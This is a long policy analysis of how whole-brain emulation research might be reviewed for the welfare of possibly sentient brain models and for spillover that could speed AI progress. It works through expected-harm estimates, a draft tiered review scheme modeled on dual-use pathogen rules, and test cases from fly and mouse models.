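A virtual animal may limp or run away as if in pain even when its behavior has little to do with its brain. Benjamin Cowley, the neuroscientist who suggested testing scrambled connectomes, told The Transmitter that even a network of 300 neurons has enough variety in its activity for deep learning to turn it into realistic leg movements. Programmers could presumably produce a convincing limp the same way. But a model of mouse cortex without a body couldn't limp or cry out even if it felt pain.

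Sandberg thinks we may have to build a human emulation and ask whether it is conscious and in pain. Asking would reveal more than watching a fly, especially about which experiences the emulation found unpleasant. But an accurate emulation would say it was conscious, because the person it copied would. Chalmers and Tononi could both predict that answer but would still disagree about whether it was true.

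Reviewers would learn more from what happens inside the model. For example, researchers could simulate an anesthetic and check whether activity in the model's pain pathways changes as it does in a living mouse. A good match would show that the model reproduces the mechanism. This is the strongest evidence available, but it would not prove that the model feels anything.

### Emma, an emulated human

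Bradley and Saad illustrate the most serious case with a fictional emulation called Emma. In 2080 a company builds her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her processing is barely coherent. After the equivalent of several million years, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or in psychosis, and she needs another million years or so of trial and error before she can think clearly.

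The company then trains her to be safe and useful. It erases her memories, deceives her about where she is, and makes her feel stress or fear when she has unwanted thoughts. It also puts her through bereavement and betrayal to see whether her goals change. This stage takes about 10 million years of her time but less than two years of ours. Further tests on many copies add about 10 billion subjective years.

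Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this treatment, including the infliction of suffering, the destruction of copies, deception and confinement. They reject the defense that giving Emma pleasure could make up for the harm, partly because a benefit to one copy does not compensate another. They also doubt the excuse that a less ethical competitor would otherwise get there first, since every company could say the same and so keep the race going. They warn that the company would have a reason to prevent the *appearance* of suffering, whether or not it prevented the suffering. A reviewer should therefore be wary of an emulation trained not to complain.

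The scenario is persuasive largely because it assumes that Emma's mental abilities match a normal adult's and that scientists in 2080 have strong evidence that a perfect emulation would be conscious. But Bradley and Saad think the conclusion holds on today's evidence too. They consider it reasonable to assign a probability of 50% or more to Emma being conscious and having moral interests, and unreasonable to assign less than 1% to her having interests at least comparable to an ordinary human's.

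The 1% minimum is a judgment, and a convinced supporter of integrated information theory might well choose a lower figure for an emulation on an ordinary computer. But the scale of the testing still makes the risk hard to dismiss. If there is a 1% chance that 10 billion subjective years are conscious, the expected total is 100 million years of experience, much of it unpleasant.

### An expected-harm estimate

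A committee could apply the same reasoning to a more modest project. Suppose that a team wants to test a pain drug on the imaginary mouse model. The expected harm is the probability of sentience × intensity × duration × number of copies. All the inputs here are invented:

- The probability that the model is sentient is 10%. This assumes a 95% chance that mice are sentient, a 50% chance that the right computation on an ordinary computer is enough, and a 20% chance that this model performs it, which multiply to 9.5%.
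- The intensity of the pain is 0.5, where 1 is the worst pain a mouse can feel.
- Each run lasts two hours in the model's own time.
- The team runs 1,000 copies.

The answer is 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 × 1,000 = 100, in units equal to one hour of the worst pain a mouse can feel. It rises or falls in direct proportion to the probability of sentience:

| Probability of sentience | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 hour |
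| 1% | 10 hours |
| 10% | 100 hours |
| 50% | 500 hours |

Well-informed people could defend any of these probabilities, so a committee cannot use the estimate to tell whether the expected harm is closer to one hour or to 500. An average of 100 hours is also misleading. The copies share the same design and hardware, so probably either all are sentient or none are, and the team would face a 90% chance of causing no suffering and a 10% chance of causing 1,000 hours of it.

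The other inputs are uncertain too. Nobody knows how to measure the intensity of an emulation's pain, and a distorted model might feel something worse than any mouse can. Philosophers disagree about whether running exactly the same computation twice produces two experiences or one, though this matters less if each copy receives different stimuli.

Still, a committee could reduce the expected harm without agreeing on a theory of consciousness. If the team could answer its question with 20 runs instead of 1,000, the expected harm would be 10 hours even at a 50% probability of sentience. That is a tenth of the original estimate, although the assumed probability is five times as high.

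## Could emulation research speed up artificial intelligence?

Running fewer copies of an emulation lowers the welfare risk, but it doesn't limit what researchers learn from building one. In principle, that knowledge could help AI developers long before anyone completes a human emulation, though there is little sign that it has done so yet. AI developers would most want an accurate account of how brains learn, and emulation researchers are a long way from having one.

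### The partial-emulation argument

Some people who fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity think emulation research makes this more likely. They don't object to a finished human emulation, which they expect would share human values and might help to keep other AI under control. They worry about what researchers would produce on the way there. The argument has four steps:

1. Researchers will learn to emulate the brain gradually. Some species, regions and cell types are easier to study than others, and a neuron's split-second electrical behavior is easier to model than changes that take days.
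2. Some partial results will capture mechanisms that make brains intelligent. A partial emulation need not think or speak, and even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron might count.
3. AI developers can use such a mechanism without the rest of the brain. If a model of mouse cortex learned well, they could enlarge it and train it on other tasks, whether or not the result still resembled a mouse.
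4. AI developers are better equipped to turn a partial result into a powerful system, and they don't need to copy anyone accurately. They would probably get there first.

On this view, solving almost the whole problem would be very good for humanity, but solving 5% to 95% of it would be bad. Any research program is far more likely to end up in that middle range.

Missing data makes the problem worse. Some fly modelers already set unknown values by training the model until it performs a task or matches an animal's behavior. This training can make the model more capable without making it more like a brain, and it shows AI developers how to do the same.

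Critics of emulation have considered two ways to keep the research from speeding up AI. A secret project could complete an emulation before releasing anything, but it would need many specialists for many years, and some would leave and take their knowledge with them. Researchers could instead copy only the brain's fast electrical activity and leave out learning, but the result might behave like a person for only about 30 seconds, which would make it little more useful than a language model.

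The first step of the argument is hard to dispute, because the field already works this way. The third is more doubtful, since a mechanism that works in a brain may be useless in a system with a different design. Even the critics accept that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far. They say this is because neuroscience has not got very far yet. That is plausible, but it means their argument rests on a forecast with no track record.

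### The older debate

Many of the first people to worry about AI hoped that emulation would come before other kinds of human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI*, Salamon (2011) reported that the vast majority of workshop participants informally polled at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon added that emulation would not be a stable end state but might help people build safe AI afterwards.

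A two-day workshop after the 2011 summit considered whether to speed up emulation research. Participants put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI designed from scratch came first. Even so, their best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology, because doing so would probably bring superintelligent machines sooner. The workshop's report acknowledged many shortcomings in how these opinions were gathered, so the 14% is little more than a record of what a small group of worried people thought.

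In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, AI the least safe of three routes to AGI, according to Daniel Eth's *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). He thought it would be messier than AI designed from scratch, and so harder to align with chosen values. It would also lack safeguards that a copied human brain would have, such as compassion. If Bostrom is right, spillover from emulation research could make AI more dangerous as well as speed up its arrival.

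Eth nevertheless argues that getting emulation before AI designed from scratch would be safer. He expects designed AI, which would be more powerful, to follow even if emulation comes first, but thinks emulated people could handle that transition better than biological people, partly because they might be more intelligent and think faster. He also argues that much of the brain's information processing happens at a scale smaller than the cell. Emulation would therefore need nanoscale probes, and he thinks developing them would favor emulation over neuromorphic AI.

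One could accept Eth's conclusion about which technology should arrive first and still oppose the research needed to develop it first. His case for probes is weaker, because designers of neuromorphic AI could use the same data. Probes would improve safety only if they helped emulation researchers more than they helped those designers.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, agrees that a project aiming for complete human emulations would probably do more harm than good. But he thinks that people should judge brain research by what it would reveal and that some connectomics projects are among the most useful things anyone could do for AI safety.

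Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The cortex runs what he considers a large and fairly uniform learning algorithm, which AI developers would very much like to have. Other regions, including the hypothalamus, contain a few thousand small groups of neurons that produce innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. Understanding compassion might be very helpful to someone trying to build a kind AI, though it isn't needed to build a powerful one.

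Byrnes expects a complete mouse connectome to add little to what is known about the cortex, which is already described in tens of thousands of papers. A connectome is also a snapshot, so it might help to show what an animal knows but not how it works out something new, and language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge. The map could do much more for research on drives. Byrnes estimates that scientists carefully characterize about ten of the relevant neuron groups a year, and at that rate a few thousand would take centuries. A map could help scientists choose which cells to study, though it wouldn't show which ones are responsible for compassion.

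Byrnes also considers it impractical to emulate a brain without understanding it. He points out that the fastest modern computer could not run *Pong*, a video game from 1972, in real time by simulating every transistor. The comparison fits a molecule-by-molecule brain model better than the simple neuron models in use today, since a fly-sized model of the simple kind runs on a gaming computer. Byrnes's view also partly supports the critics, because if researchers have to understand the brain's algorithms to emulate it, a successful project will have found the algorithms that AI developers want.

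The critics reply that funders cannot reliably tell good projects from bad ones. People in AI safety have often defended work that sped AI up slightly by saying it would make AI much safer. The critics think the results were poor and that grantmakers failed to predict this. They compare funders to buyers at a used car lot, who cannot identify the good deal that is probably there. A map of the whole brain also includes the cortex, even if the funder cares only about the hypothalamus.

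Byrnes answers that past failures justify skepticism but not refusing to consider the argument for a particular project. He is right, but he also makes the funders' problem look harder. He says many researchers developing new kinds of AI sincerely describe their work as good for safety, and he expects them to convince colleagues and regulators too. In dual-use review, investigators assess their own work first, so an investigator who wrongly believes a project is good for safety could keep it from ever reaching a committee.

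His test is more useful than a general question about safety. He asks whether people would have to discover a result anyway to build powerful AI. If so, publishing it early probably speeds AI up, however much it also helps with alignment. A learning algorithm for the cortex would fail this test, and a circuit for loneliness would probably pass.

### The 2026 memo

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo posted under the name djbinder, takes a different view from both Eth and the critics. It argues that human emulation will almost certainly arrive after AGI, cost too much to compete with it and do little to speed it up.

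| Question | The memo's estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips needed to run one human emulation | 10,000–40,000, measured in Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip |
| Cost per hour | $20,000–$80,000 |
| Highest speed | About five times that of a living brain |
| Emulations that 1% of the world's AI chips could run at the end of 2026 | About 20 |

The number of chips depends on how the program handles synapses. A simple program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, which would take 400,000 to 1 million chips. But neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so a program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives can avoid most of that work. Memory then becomes the limit, because the state of all the synapses takes up three to five petabytes. Storing it at 80 gigabytes per chip takes 37,500 to 62,500 chips, so most of the memo's range is possible only if researchers can compress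 the model.

At the central estimate of $40,000 an hour, an emulated expert would cost 40 to 200 times as much as a living one paid $200 an hour, depending on how fast the emulation ran. This cost is a strong argument against using emulated workers, but it matters much less for spillover into AI, because an AI developer could use a learning rule from the brain without running the rest of the brain.

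In a memo, djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. The calculation assumes that neuroscience contributes 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is 7% of the world's annual spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.21% of a year, or about 18 hours. The memo's high estimate is four days. According to djbinder, Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the appendix that contains this calculation. The 7% figure is inconsistent with the main text, which puts global funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year. That would make the share 20% and the delay avoided about two days.

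Both figures are tiny, but they are averages, and the critics are worried about a rare breakthrough. The appendix also considers this case, supposing a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience makes a discovery that speeds AI up by five years. That is equivalent to contributing 10% of AI progress and would raise the estimate to about two and a half days. But this still assumes that emulation research is no more likely than other relevant neuroscience to make the discovery, and the critics think it is much more likely. An average can also hide very different risks. A guaranteed delay or speed-up of one day hardly matters, but a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting AGI five years early has almost the same average and might matter a great deal.

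The memo's author is also skeptical of Eth's hopes and sees no strong reason to trust an emulated person more than a carefully tested AI system. Drugs and small genetic differences can noticeably change how people think, so a slightly inaccurate emulation might be "effectively drunk or insane". Language models also already contain a great deal of information about human values. The author thinks emulations could make a large difference only if they proved useful for safety and governments agreed to stop AI development long enough for someone to build them, and puts the chance of both at 1%.

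### How much spillover is still possible?

AI has become highly capable without copying the brain. The science historian Matthew Cobb calls the 1940s model behind artificial neural networks "complete rubbish" as an account of real nervous systems in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). Yet systems descended from that model have solved scientific problems that people had struggled with for decades. When the 2011 workshop met, it was much less clear which route would lead to powerful AI, and brain research might have supplied the missing idea. By late 2026 AI companies have a method that works and keeps improving, so a new idea from neuroscience would probably make less difference.

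Emulation research could still contribute to AI. Brains use very little power, and animals keep learning throughout their lives, so a method derived from brains might make AI cheaper or more adaptable even if AI is already more capable than brains in other ways.

Spillover would matter more if governments paused or restricted conventional AI development. Researchers could still use small computers to look for the brain's algorithms and publish the results as neuroscience, which might shorten the pause. This is why the critics regard emulation research as effectively AI research. But djbinder thinks emulations would be most useful during a pause, so a pause would increase both the possible benefit and the possible harm.

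Supporters of emulation who expect emulated people to outperform AI must think brains have abilities that AI lacks. Building an emulation would put those abilities on a computer, where other people might copy them. Eth's argument avoids part of this problem because it also relies on the compassion an emulated person would keep.

### Evidence of transfer

No published result from 2025 or 2026 appears to show that a connectome or a brain emulation improved a leading AI system. The clearest evidence shows that people are funding attempts to achieve this.

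The Astera Institute, a nonprofit, is making the largest commitment. Astera (2025) announced a neuroscience program under Doris Tsao, with more than $600 million over ten years. In February 2026, its co-founder Jed McCaleb committed over $1 billion in the next decade to AGI research that draws on the brain, led by Dileep George, formerly of Google DeepMind (*Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). The two programs are meant to work together, and Astera expects principles found in the brain to guide the design of "world models", which AI systems use to represent and predict their surroundings.

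Flourish, a startup, wants to build AI models that need far less power than language models. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that investors valued it at $2.5 billion and that Bezos supplied about a fifth of the new money. The company says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the human brain to process information.

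Both organizations mainly want to learn the brain's principles rather than emulate a brain. AI developers would use emulation research in the same way if the partial-emulation argument is right. But investors also back ideas that fail, and these sums show only that some well-informed people think a transfer is possible. The lack of published results is not conclusive either, since a company that found a valuable algorithm might keep it secret.

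Some emulation researchers also want their findings to transfer to other systems. Schons describes emulations as a tool for studying nature's solutions to computing problems "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". A reviewer could not treat spillover from such a project as an unlikely accident.

The longer history suggests that ideas rarely transfer from neuroscience to AI. According to the memo's appendix, the best example is convolutional networks, an image-recognition design inspired by the visual system, but even they relied on a shortcut that brains don't use. Another common example is temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from the gap between the reward it predicted and what happened next. But its inventor drew on psychology and mathematics, and neuroscientists found a matching dopamine signal almost a decade later. By the appendix's generous count, neuroscience influenced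 about 20% of major AI advances over the field's whole history, about 5% in the past 15 years and almost none in the past five.

The appendix also argues that AI companies would spend far more on neuroscience if it were a good source of ideas. This is weaker evidence, because companies often neglect research that may take decades to produce results. Astera and the investors in Flourish are in effect betting that the rest of the industry has wrongly neglected neuroscience.

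### Which outputs could AI developers use?

An emulation project produces several kinds of output, and some would be much easier to use than others. The illustrative ranking below starts with the most directly usable.

| Output | What an AI developer would have to do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rules | Add the rule to an AI system and train it | Existing rules fit particular laboratory experiments but may not hold in a living brain |
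| Trained models | Copy the software, then enlarge or retrain it | The best whole-brain models reproduce a few fly reflexes |
| Tools | Adapt software or hardware made for neuroscience | Useful for mapping and simulation, with no clear benefit to leading AI systems |
| Wiring maps | Work out what a circuit computes, then design an artificial version | Complete for the worm and the adult fly |
| Raw images | Trace the neurons, then do everything a wiring map requires | Of little use to AI without further work |

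Among the outputs of emulation research that could speed up AI, a learning rule comes first because it might take only a few lines of code and could work in systems that otherwise look nothing like a brain. It is also the hardest output to obtain. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to signals within milliseconds, but they know much less about how synapses change over hours and how connections form and disappear over weeks, partly because mapping synapses destroys the tissue.

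One way to fill the gap is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and measure how they change. The memo puts the cost at about $100 million for a million measurements and $5–10 billion for 100 million, and nobody knows how many would be enough. A funder would therefore easily notice a full attempt. But an AI developer might not need the full answer. A small laboratory could find a rough rule that improves an AI system even if it describes real neurons badly.

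Trained models are the easiest output to copy, but today's are hardly worth copying, because a model of how a fly grooms itself would not improve a language model. A model of a mouse brain that could learn new tasks would be more worth copying. Some future models may also come from research that is not strictly brain emulation. Stanford researchers plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that they will collect over five years, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

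The effect of emulation tools on AI progress is hard to judge. Software that traces neurons is a product of AI research, so the benefit has mostly gone from AI to neuroscience. A more efficient way to simulate spiking neurons would help emulation but do little for ordinary AI systems, which don't use spikes, though it could help a company designing brain-like chips.

A wiring map would rank higher if researchers released it with other data. An AI developer who had only a map of mouse cortex would have to guess what the circuit does. Recordings made while the same animal learned a task would narrow the guesses and might reveal part of the learning rule.

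## Which emulation experiments would the review list, and at which tier?

A review modeled on the 2024 policy would mainly cover experiments that run models of animal brains, plus a few results that AI developers could easily use. Most neuroscience would be exempt. The draft below adapts the policy's three conditions: a listed agent, a listed outcome and a judgment of risk. It is an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

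### The three conditions, translated

In place of pathogens and toxins, the draft lists nervous systems and the kinds of model or data that researchers make from them:

- a running model of most of the neurons in a vertebrate's brain
- a running model of a whole region of a mammal's brain, if its connections can change with experience
- a running model of most of an insect's brain, if it has a body and can learn
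- a model, of any size, of how a mammal's cortex learns
- a complete wiring map of a mammal's brain.

Conditional entries have a precedent. The United States Government left the milder type of mpox virus off its 2024 list unless it carried virulence genes from the deadlier type. Similarly, a fly model would join the emulation list only once it had a body and could learn.

A listed project would need review only if researchers could reasonably anticipate that it would do at least one of seven things:

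1. add or activate circuits for pain, fear, hunger or reward
2. let the model learn, so that the effects of an experience last
3. remove or distort circuits that normally limit distress
4. take the model's total running time past an agreed limit, through more copies, longer runs or higher speed
5. produce a learning rule that works outside the brain model it came from
6. produce a trained model that others could enlarge or retrain for unrelated tasks
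7. release a wiring map together with recordings of the same animal learning.

The first four outcomes concern welfare risk and the other three concern capabilities spillover.

The third condition would still require judgment. For welfare, reviewers would ask whether the work could plausibly cause severe, prolonged or widespread suffering. For spillover, they would ask whether others could use the result, with little or no modification, to make AI significantly more capable. A "yes" to either question would satisfy the condition.

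### Two tiers and an exempt class

| Class | What belongs in it | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Recordings, partial maps, models of single neurons or small circuits, models that only predict recorded activity, and general software tools | Nobody, unless the work gains a listed outcome |
| Institutional tier | Projects that meet all three conditions but do not belong in the panel tier | The institution's committee, then the funder |
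| Panel tier | A running model of most of a mammal's brain that can learn or has working pain circuits; any running model of most of a human brain; a learning rule that has improved unrelated AI systems or that experts expect to do so | The same two bodies, then an independent panel |

The exempt class follows the US government's 2024 guidance, which listed experiments that did not typically need Category 2 review, such as disease surveillance and making vaccines from weakened viruses. Investigators still had to watch for unexpected results. The draft keeps that duty but bases exemptions on what an experiment does, regardless of its purpose. A team that activates pain circuits to test a medicine would therefore need review. Today's models of mouse cortex cover only small pieces of it and would be exempt unless researchers used them to study learning.

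The guidance also recommended that investigators check for the higher category first. That order would suit emulation too, because the panel tier lists few experiments and most scientists could quickly rule it out.

Funders have already received proposals for such projects. Bing Wen Brunton, whose team used a worm's connectome to make a fly's body walk, told The Transmitter that she had reviewed several grant applications for similar work.

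### Checkpoints from recording to release

An emulation project may last for years, and many important facts about its risks are unknown when researchers apply for funding. The draft therefore adds a checkpoint at each stage.

| Stage | What becomes knowable | Main risk | What triggers review | What forces a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | How neurons respond as an animal behaves or learns | Spillover | A plan to map the same brain and release both datasets | The data reveal a general learning rule |
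| Mapping | Which circuits the brain contains and how they connect | Spillover | Completion of a whole mammal brain, if the release will include recordings of learning | Someone else publishes the data needed to make the map run |
| Modeling | Which mechanisms for pain, reward and learning the model includes | Both | Adding any listed outcome | A learning rule works in an unrelated network |
| First run | Whether the model's activity resembles the animal's | Welfare | Any first run of a listed model | Activity in pain circuits continues after the stimulus ends |
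| Embodiment | What the model approaches and avoids | Welfare | Adding signals for injury, hunger or threat | The model learns an avoidance that nobody planned |
| Copying | The number of runs and their total length | Welfare | A request to exceed the agreed running time | The total reaches the limit |
| Release | What other people could do with the results | Spillover | A plan to publish a learning rule, a trained model or matched data | New evidence that the result improves an AI system |

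The first run needs its own checkpoint because models can behave in ways their makers did not intend. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a fly model of 172,433 neurons and gave it an artificial smell. About two thirds of the model's odor-memory cells responded, compared with 5–10% in a living fly, and they kept firing after the input stopped. The team traced this to a loop of neurons whose connections were more strongly excitatory in the model than they seem to be in a real fly. The error is probably harmless in a smell circuit, but it could mean constant pain in a mouse model's pain circuits, so the draft would have the team halt the run.

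A halt is simpler for an emulation than for a virus, because researchers can save the model's state and stop the program, and the model does not change until someone restarts it. But people who have read a learning rule will still know it after the program stops.

The halt at the mapping stage is based on the 2026 policy. According to ASPR, researchers whose project the ITPRB has reviewed should stop if "the research or context" changes in a way that raises the risk. A wiring map could become riskier without its makers doing anything, for example if another laboratory worked out how to infer each synapse's strength. The halt would then apply to the map's release, since stopping the imaging would achieve little.

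Approval to emulate one species would not cover another. In Bradley and Saad's story of Emma, an emulated human, the company first emulates flies, mice and rhesus monkeys, and it expects to need trial and error with each new brain. Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI?*, suggests that an AI system may be a different subject after a major update and so need a new assessment. Modelers may adjust an emulation every day, so for work on the same species the draft requires a new assessment only when a change adds a listed outcome.

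### An embodied fly model

The model by Minnick and colleagues is a good first test because it can learn, which Eon's fly could not. The team ran the wiring with parameters from an earlier model and did not train it. In a simulated body, the fly reached 95% of the odor sources in nine arenas. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, the fly reached 18%. Critics had wanted this control from Eon, and it is much better evidence that the wiring matters.

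The researchers then paired an odor with a signal that stood for punishment and weakened certain synapses. All 20 simulated flies had gone to the odor before training, but afterwards they turned away from it and none reached it.

Under the draft, this project would fall in the institutional tier, because the model covers most of an insect's brain, has a body and learns. The committee could reasonably approve it in one meeting. The learning mechanism was already known from real flies, so there is little spillover, and the researchers imposed the punishment as a rule on the synapses. The model's dopamine neurons, which deliver this signal in a living fly, did not have to produce it. Minnick and colleagues suggest that a later version could generate the signal internally. That would count as activating a reward or punishment circuit under the draft, so the committee would review the project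 again.

Reviewers would have to distinguish two meanings of "valence". Minnick and colleagues use it for the balance between neurons that drive approach and neurons that drive avoidance, which training moved from 1.41 to −0.33. In Mikeda's framework, "affective valence" is the capacity to suffer or flourish, so the negative value Minnick and colleagues report does not show that the fly felt bad.

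Mikeda offers two ways to turn such evidence into duties. The stricter one treats a system's approach and avoidance as experienced only if there are signs that the system is aware of its own processing, and nothing in the fly model suggests that it is. The other counts indicators without assuming a theory, and one weak indicator is enough to require developers to document their design and avoid gratuitous harm, which is about right for this fly.

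The draft lists models of a brain's neurons whether or not they qualify as emulations, because a stricter definition would have excluded this project. Its model, like the one behind Eon's fly, gives every neuron the same electrical properties and so arguably falls short of a minimal brain emulation.

### A mouse connectome that is never run

Suppose a team plans to map a whole mouse brain, publish the map and never simulate it. The NIH BRAIN Initiative expects mapping on this scale to take many years. The project would create no emulation whose welfare could be at risk, and existing rules protect the living mice.

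Under the draft, a complete brain map is a listed item, but this project needs review only if it also has a listed outcome. Here, that would mean releasing recordings of the same mouse learning. If the review listed species instead, the project would need review simply because it involves a mouse. The cubic millimeter of mouse cortex that scientists have already mapped would be exempt under the draft, both because it is a small part of the brain and because the mouse was watching video clips, not learning a task.

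Others could still run the map, even though the team has promised never to. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the published FlyWire map directly into the controller of a simulated fly body. Machine-learning researchers can therefore reuse a map as a design, although a controller for a fly's legs is far from a better AI system.

AI developers may get the data before it is published. Google helped map the male fly's nervous system, as its researchers Januszewski and Jain (2026) explain in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*. For a project like that, a review of the public release would come after an AI company already had the data.

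Once the missing biological data exist, many universities could run an emulation of a mouse brain, since computing power would not be much of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory. The largest AI chips they considered hold 288 gigabytes each, so four to seven could store the model, though the estimate leaves out the overhead of passing signals between chips.

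Release is therefore the last point at which reviewers could reduce the danger. Blocking publication of the map would be hard to justify, since thousands of neuroscientists could use it and the danger depends on work that others have yet to do. The institution's committee might instead ask the team to publish the map immediately and share the recordings of learning only with approved researchers.

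### A running mouse emulation with pain pathways

A project to test painkillers on an accurate emulation of a mouse would belong in the panel tier, because the mouse is a listed source, the experiment would activate pain circuits and the possible suffering is serious.

The panel could approve it in steps. The team would first run the emulation with the injury signals disconnected and compare its resting activity with a living mouse's. The team would then try brief, mild stimuli, and stop if the pain circuits stayed active longer than a real mouse's would. It would test a drug only after these steps.

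The limit on running time would have to include debugging. For example, if a project needed 500 ten-minute test runs and then 20 two-hour runs for the final experiment, the tests would take about 83 hours and the experiment 40. Adding the runs together fits Mikeda's position that each running copy is a separate subject.

This project shows a serious gap in the draft. More than half of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. If the team left it out, the emulation would no longer contain "most of the neurons" in the brain, though its pain circuits would be intact. If the emulation's connections were also fixed, no entry on the list would cover it. Raising the threshold to the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues use for a whole brain would make the list even easier to evade.

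A better entry would cover any running model that includes a vertebrate's pain pathway, from the injury signal to the brain's response. That entry describes what the model can do, so reviewers would no longer need to count neurons.

### A published model of human cortical learning

The last test involves slices of living human cortex removed during surgery, rather than a whole brain. A university group uses the slices to work out a rule for how the synapses change, and plans to publish the rule with a working model of a few thousand neurons.

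The draft lists the project because it models learning in a mammal's cortex. The welfare risk is low, but AI developers could use a general learning rule more directly than any other output. Whether the project needs review, and at which tier, depends on whether the rule would work in AI systems that are otherwise nothing like a brain.

The phrase "reasonably anticipated" works badly here. Ideas from neuroscience have rarely improved AI, so an investigator could honestly say that any particular rule is highly unlikely to do so. Under the 2024 definition, that would put the project outside the scope of review. The same reasoning could exempt every project of this kind, including any whose rule later improved AI.

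Training an ordinary AI system with the rule would test it, but that experiment would also produce the dangerous knowledge, much as testing whether a virus spreads between ferrets may first require someone to make a virus that does. The draft would therefore require institutional review before the test and send the project to the panel if the rule beat existing methods.

This creates a bad incentive, because a group could publish without going to the panel if it never ran the test. AI developers would then run the test themselves, possibly within days. To prevent this, the committee could have a specialist test the rule privately before publication. That would take some time and money, but far less than putting every study of synapses before a panel.

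### Do outcomes work better than lists?

The four projects suggest that emulation review should follow the 2026 policy's move away from lists only part of the way.

| Project | A source list alone | Outcomes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied fly that learns | Covers every fly model or none | Covers it, along with ordinary AI agents that learn from penalties |
| Mouse connectome | Covers it, though nothing runs | Exempts it unless the release includes recordings of learning |
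| Mouse emulation with pain pathways | Covers it, unless the team leaves out enough neurons | Covers it |
| Human cortical learning | Covers it, but not the same rule from a songbird | Covers it only if someone expects the rule to improve AI |

Listing outcomes is clearly better for catching spillover into AI. An AI developer can use a learning rule regardless of which animal it came from, and songbirds are excellent learners even though they lack a cortex like a mammal's. The draft lists only cortex, so it would not cover a learning rule found in a songbird.

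For welfare, the source still matters because most of the evidence that an emulation might suffer comes from its resemblance to an animal that can. Without a source list, the criterion "learns to avoid something harmful" would cover many video game characters and warehouse robots, and reviewers would have to consider all of them.

Some models, such as Brunton's "digital sphinx", which combines a worm and a fly, do not fit a source list. An outcome test is also hard to apply to the sphinx. According to The Transmitter, the part that learned to walk was an artificial network linking the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs, so whether the model learned depends on whether that network counts as part of it.

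Living brains can be just as hard to classify. *Scientists Created Mice With Half-Human Brains* (Hashemi, 2026) reports on mice with a cortex grown from human-derived cells. The panel tier's entry for a human brain might or might not cover an emulation of such a mouse's brain. It would be sensible to assume that it did until reviewers had looked at the case.

Lists also go out of date quickly. The fly model that Eon Systems showed in March 2026 could not learn, but by October Minnick and colleagues had one that could. A list that left out flies in the spring because fly models could not learn would have needed revision by the fall. OSTP must review the 2026 policy at least every four years, but a four-year interval would be too slow for emulation.

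The 2024 guidance dealt with gaps in its list partly by encouraging scientists to ask about unlisted work voluntarily. In one of its examples, a researcher plans to make an adenovirus resistant to an experimental drug. The virus is not on the list, but she asks her committee anyway, and the committee concludes that she needs no extra precautions. An emulation review could also encourage researchers to ask about odd cases such as the sphinx, provided that asking did not delay their work by months.

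The best version of the draft would therefore keep a short source list for welfare risk, define its entries by what a model contains and can do, and drop the source list for spillover.

### Predicting virulence and predicting sentience

Both kinds of review require predictions before an experiment takes place, which virologists find difficult. The US government guidance warns that a virus may become more harmful in mice engineered to carry a human receptor without becoming more harmful in people, because the receptor can cause abnormal disease such as brain inflammation. It describes ferrets as a better guide to transmission.

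Scientists can tell which animals give misleading results by comparing those results with human outbreaks. In 2003, each person with SARS infected about three others without controls, and nearly 10% of patients died. Outbreak figures can also be wrong. The guidance gives a death rate of 40–50% for detected human cases of two types of bird flu, but notes that milder cases may have gone uncounted. Better surveillance could correct that estimate.

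Researchers can measure a pathogen's death rate, but no one can check whether a brain model that seemed likely to suffer did suffer. Reviewers therefore have no way to learn which indicators of sentience are reliable, and they can't identify a proxy comparable to the ferrets used to study human flu.

Modelers can predict what will happen inside a model, though, and then check whether they were right. Minnick and colleagues wrote down their criteria before testing 15 pathways whose roles in real flies are known, and the model met all the criteria for seven of the pathways. They also expected that a bitter taste would not suppress the model's response to sugar, but it did, as it does in a living fly. A committee that collected such predictions would gradually learn how well modelers can predict what an emulation's pain circuits will do.

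For this reason, the draft applies "reasonably anticipated" only to events that researchers can observe, such as activity in a pain circuit. If the phrase also covered sentience, investigators could dismiss nearly every project as highly unlikely to cause suffering. Mikeda cites the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who argue that a probability of about 1 in 1,000 is enough to warrant moral consideration when the possible harm is severe. A virologist would probably call a 1 in 1,000 outcome highly unlikely and leave it out of the review. The draft puts the chance of sentience under the third condition, where reviewers can weigh a small probability against the amount of suffering that could result.

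## Can one committee weigh welfare and AI spillover together?

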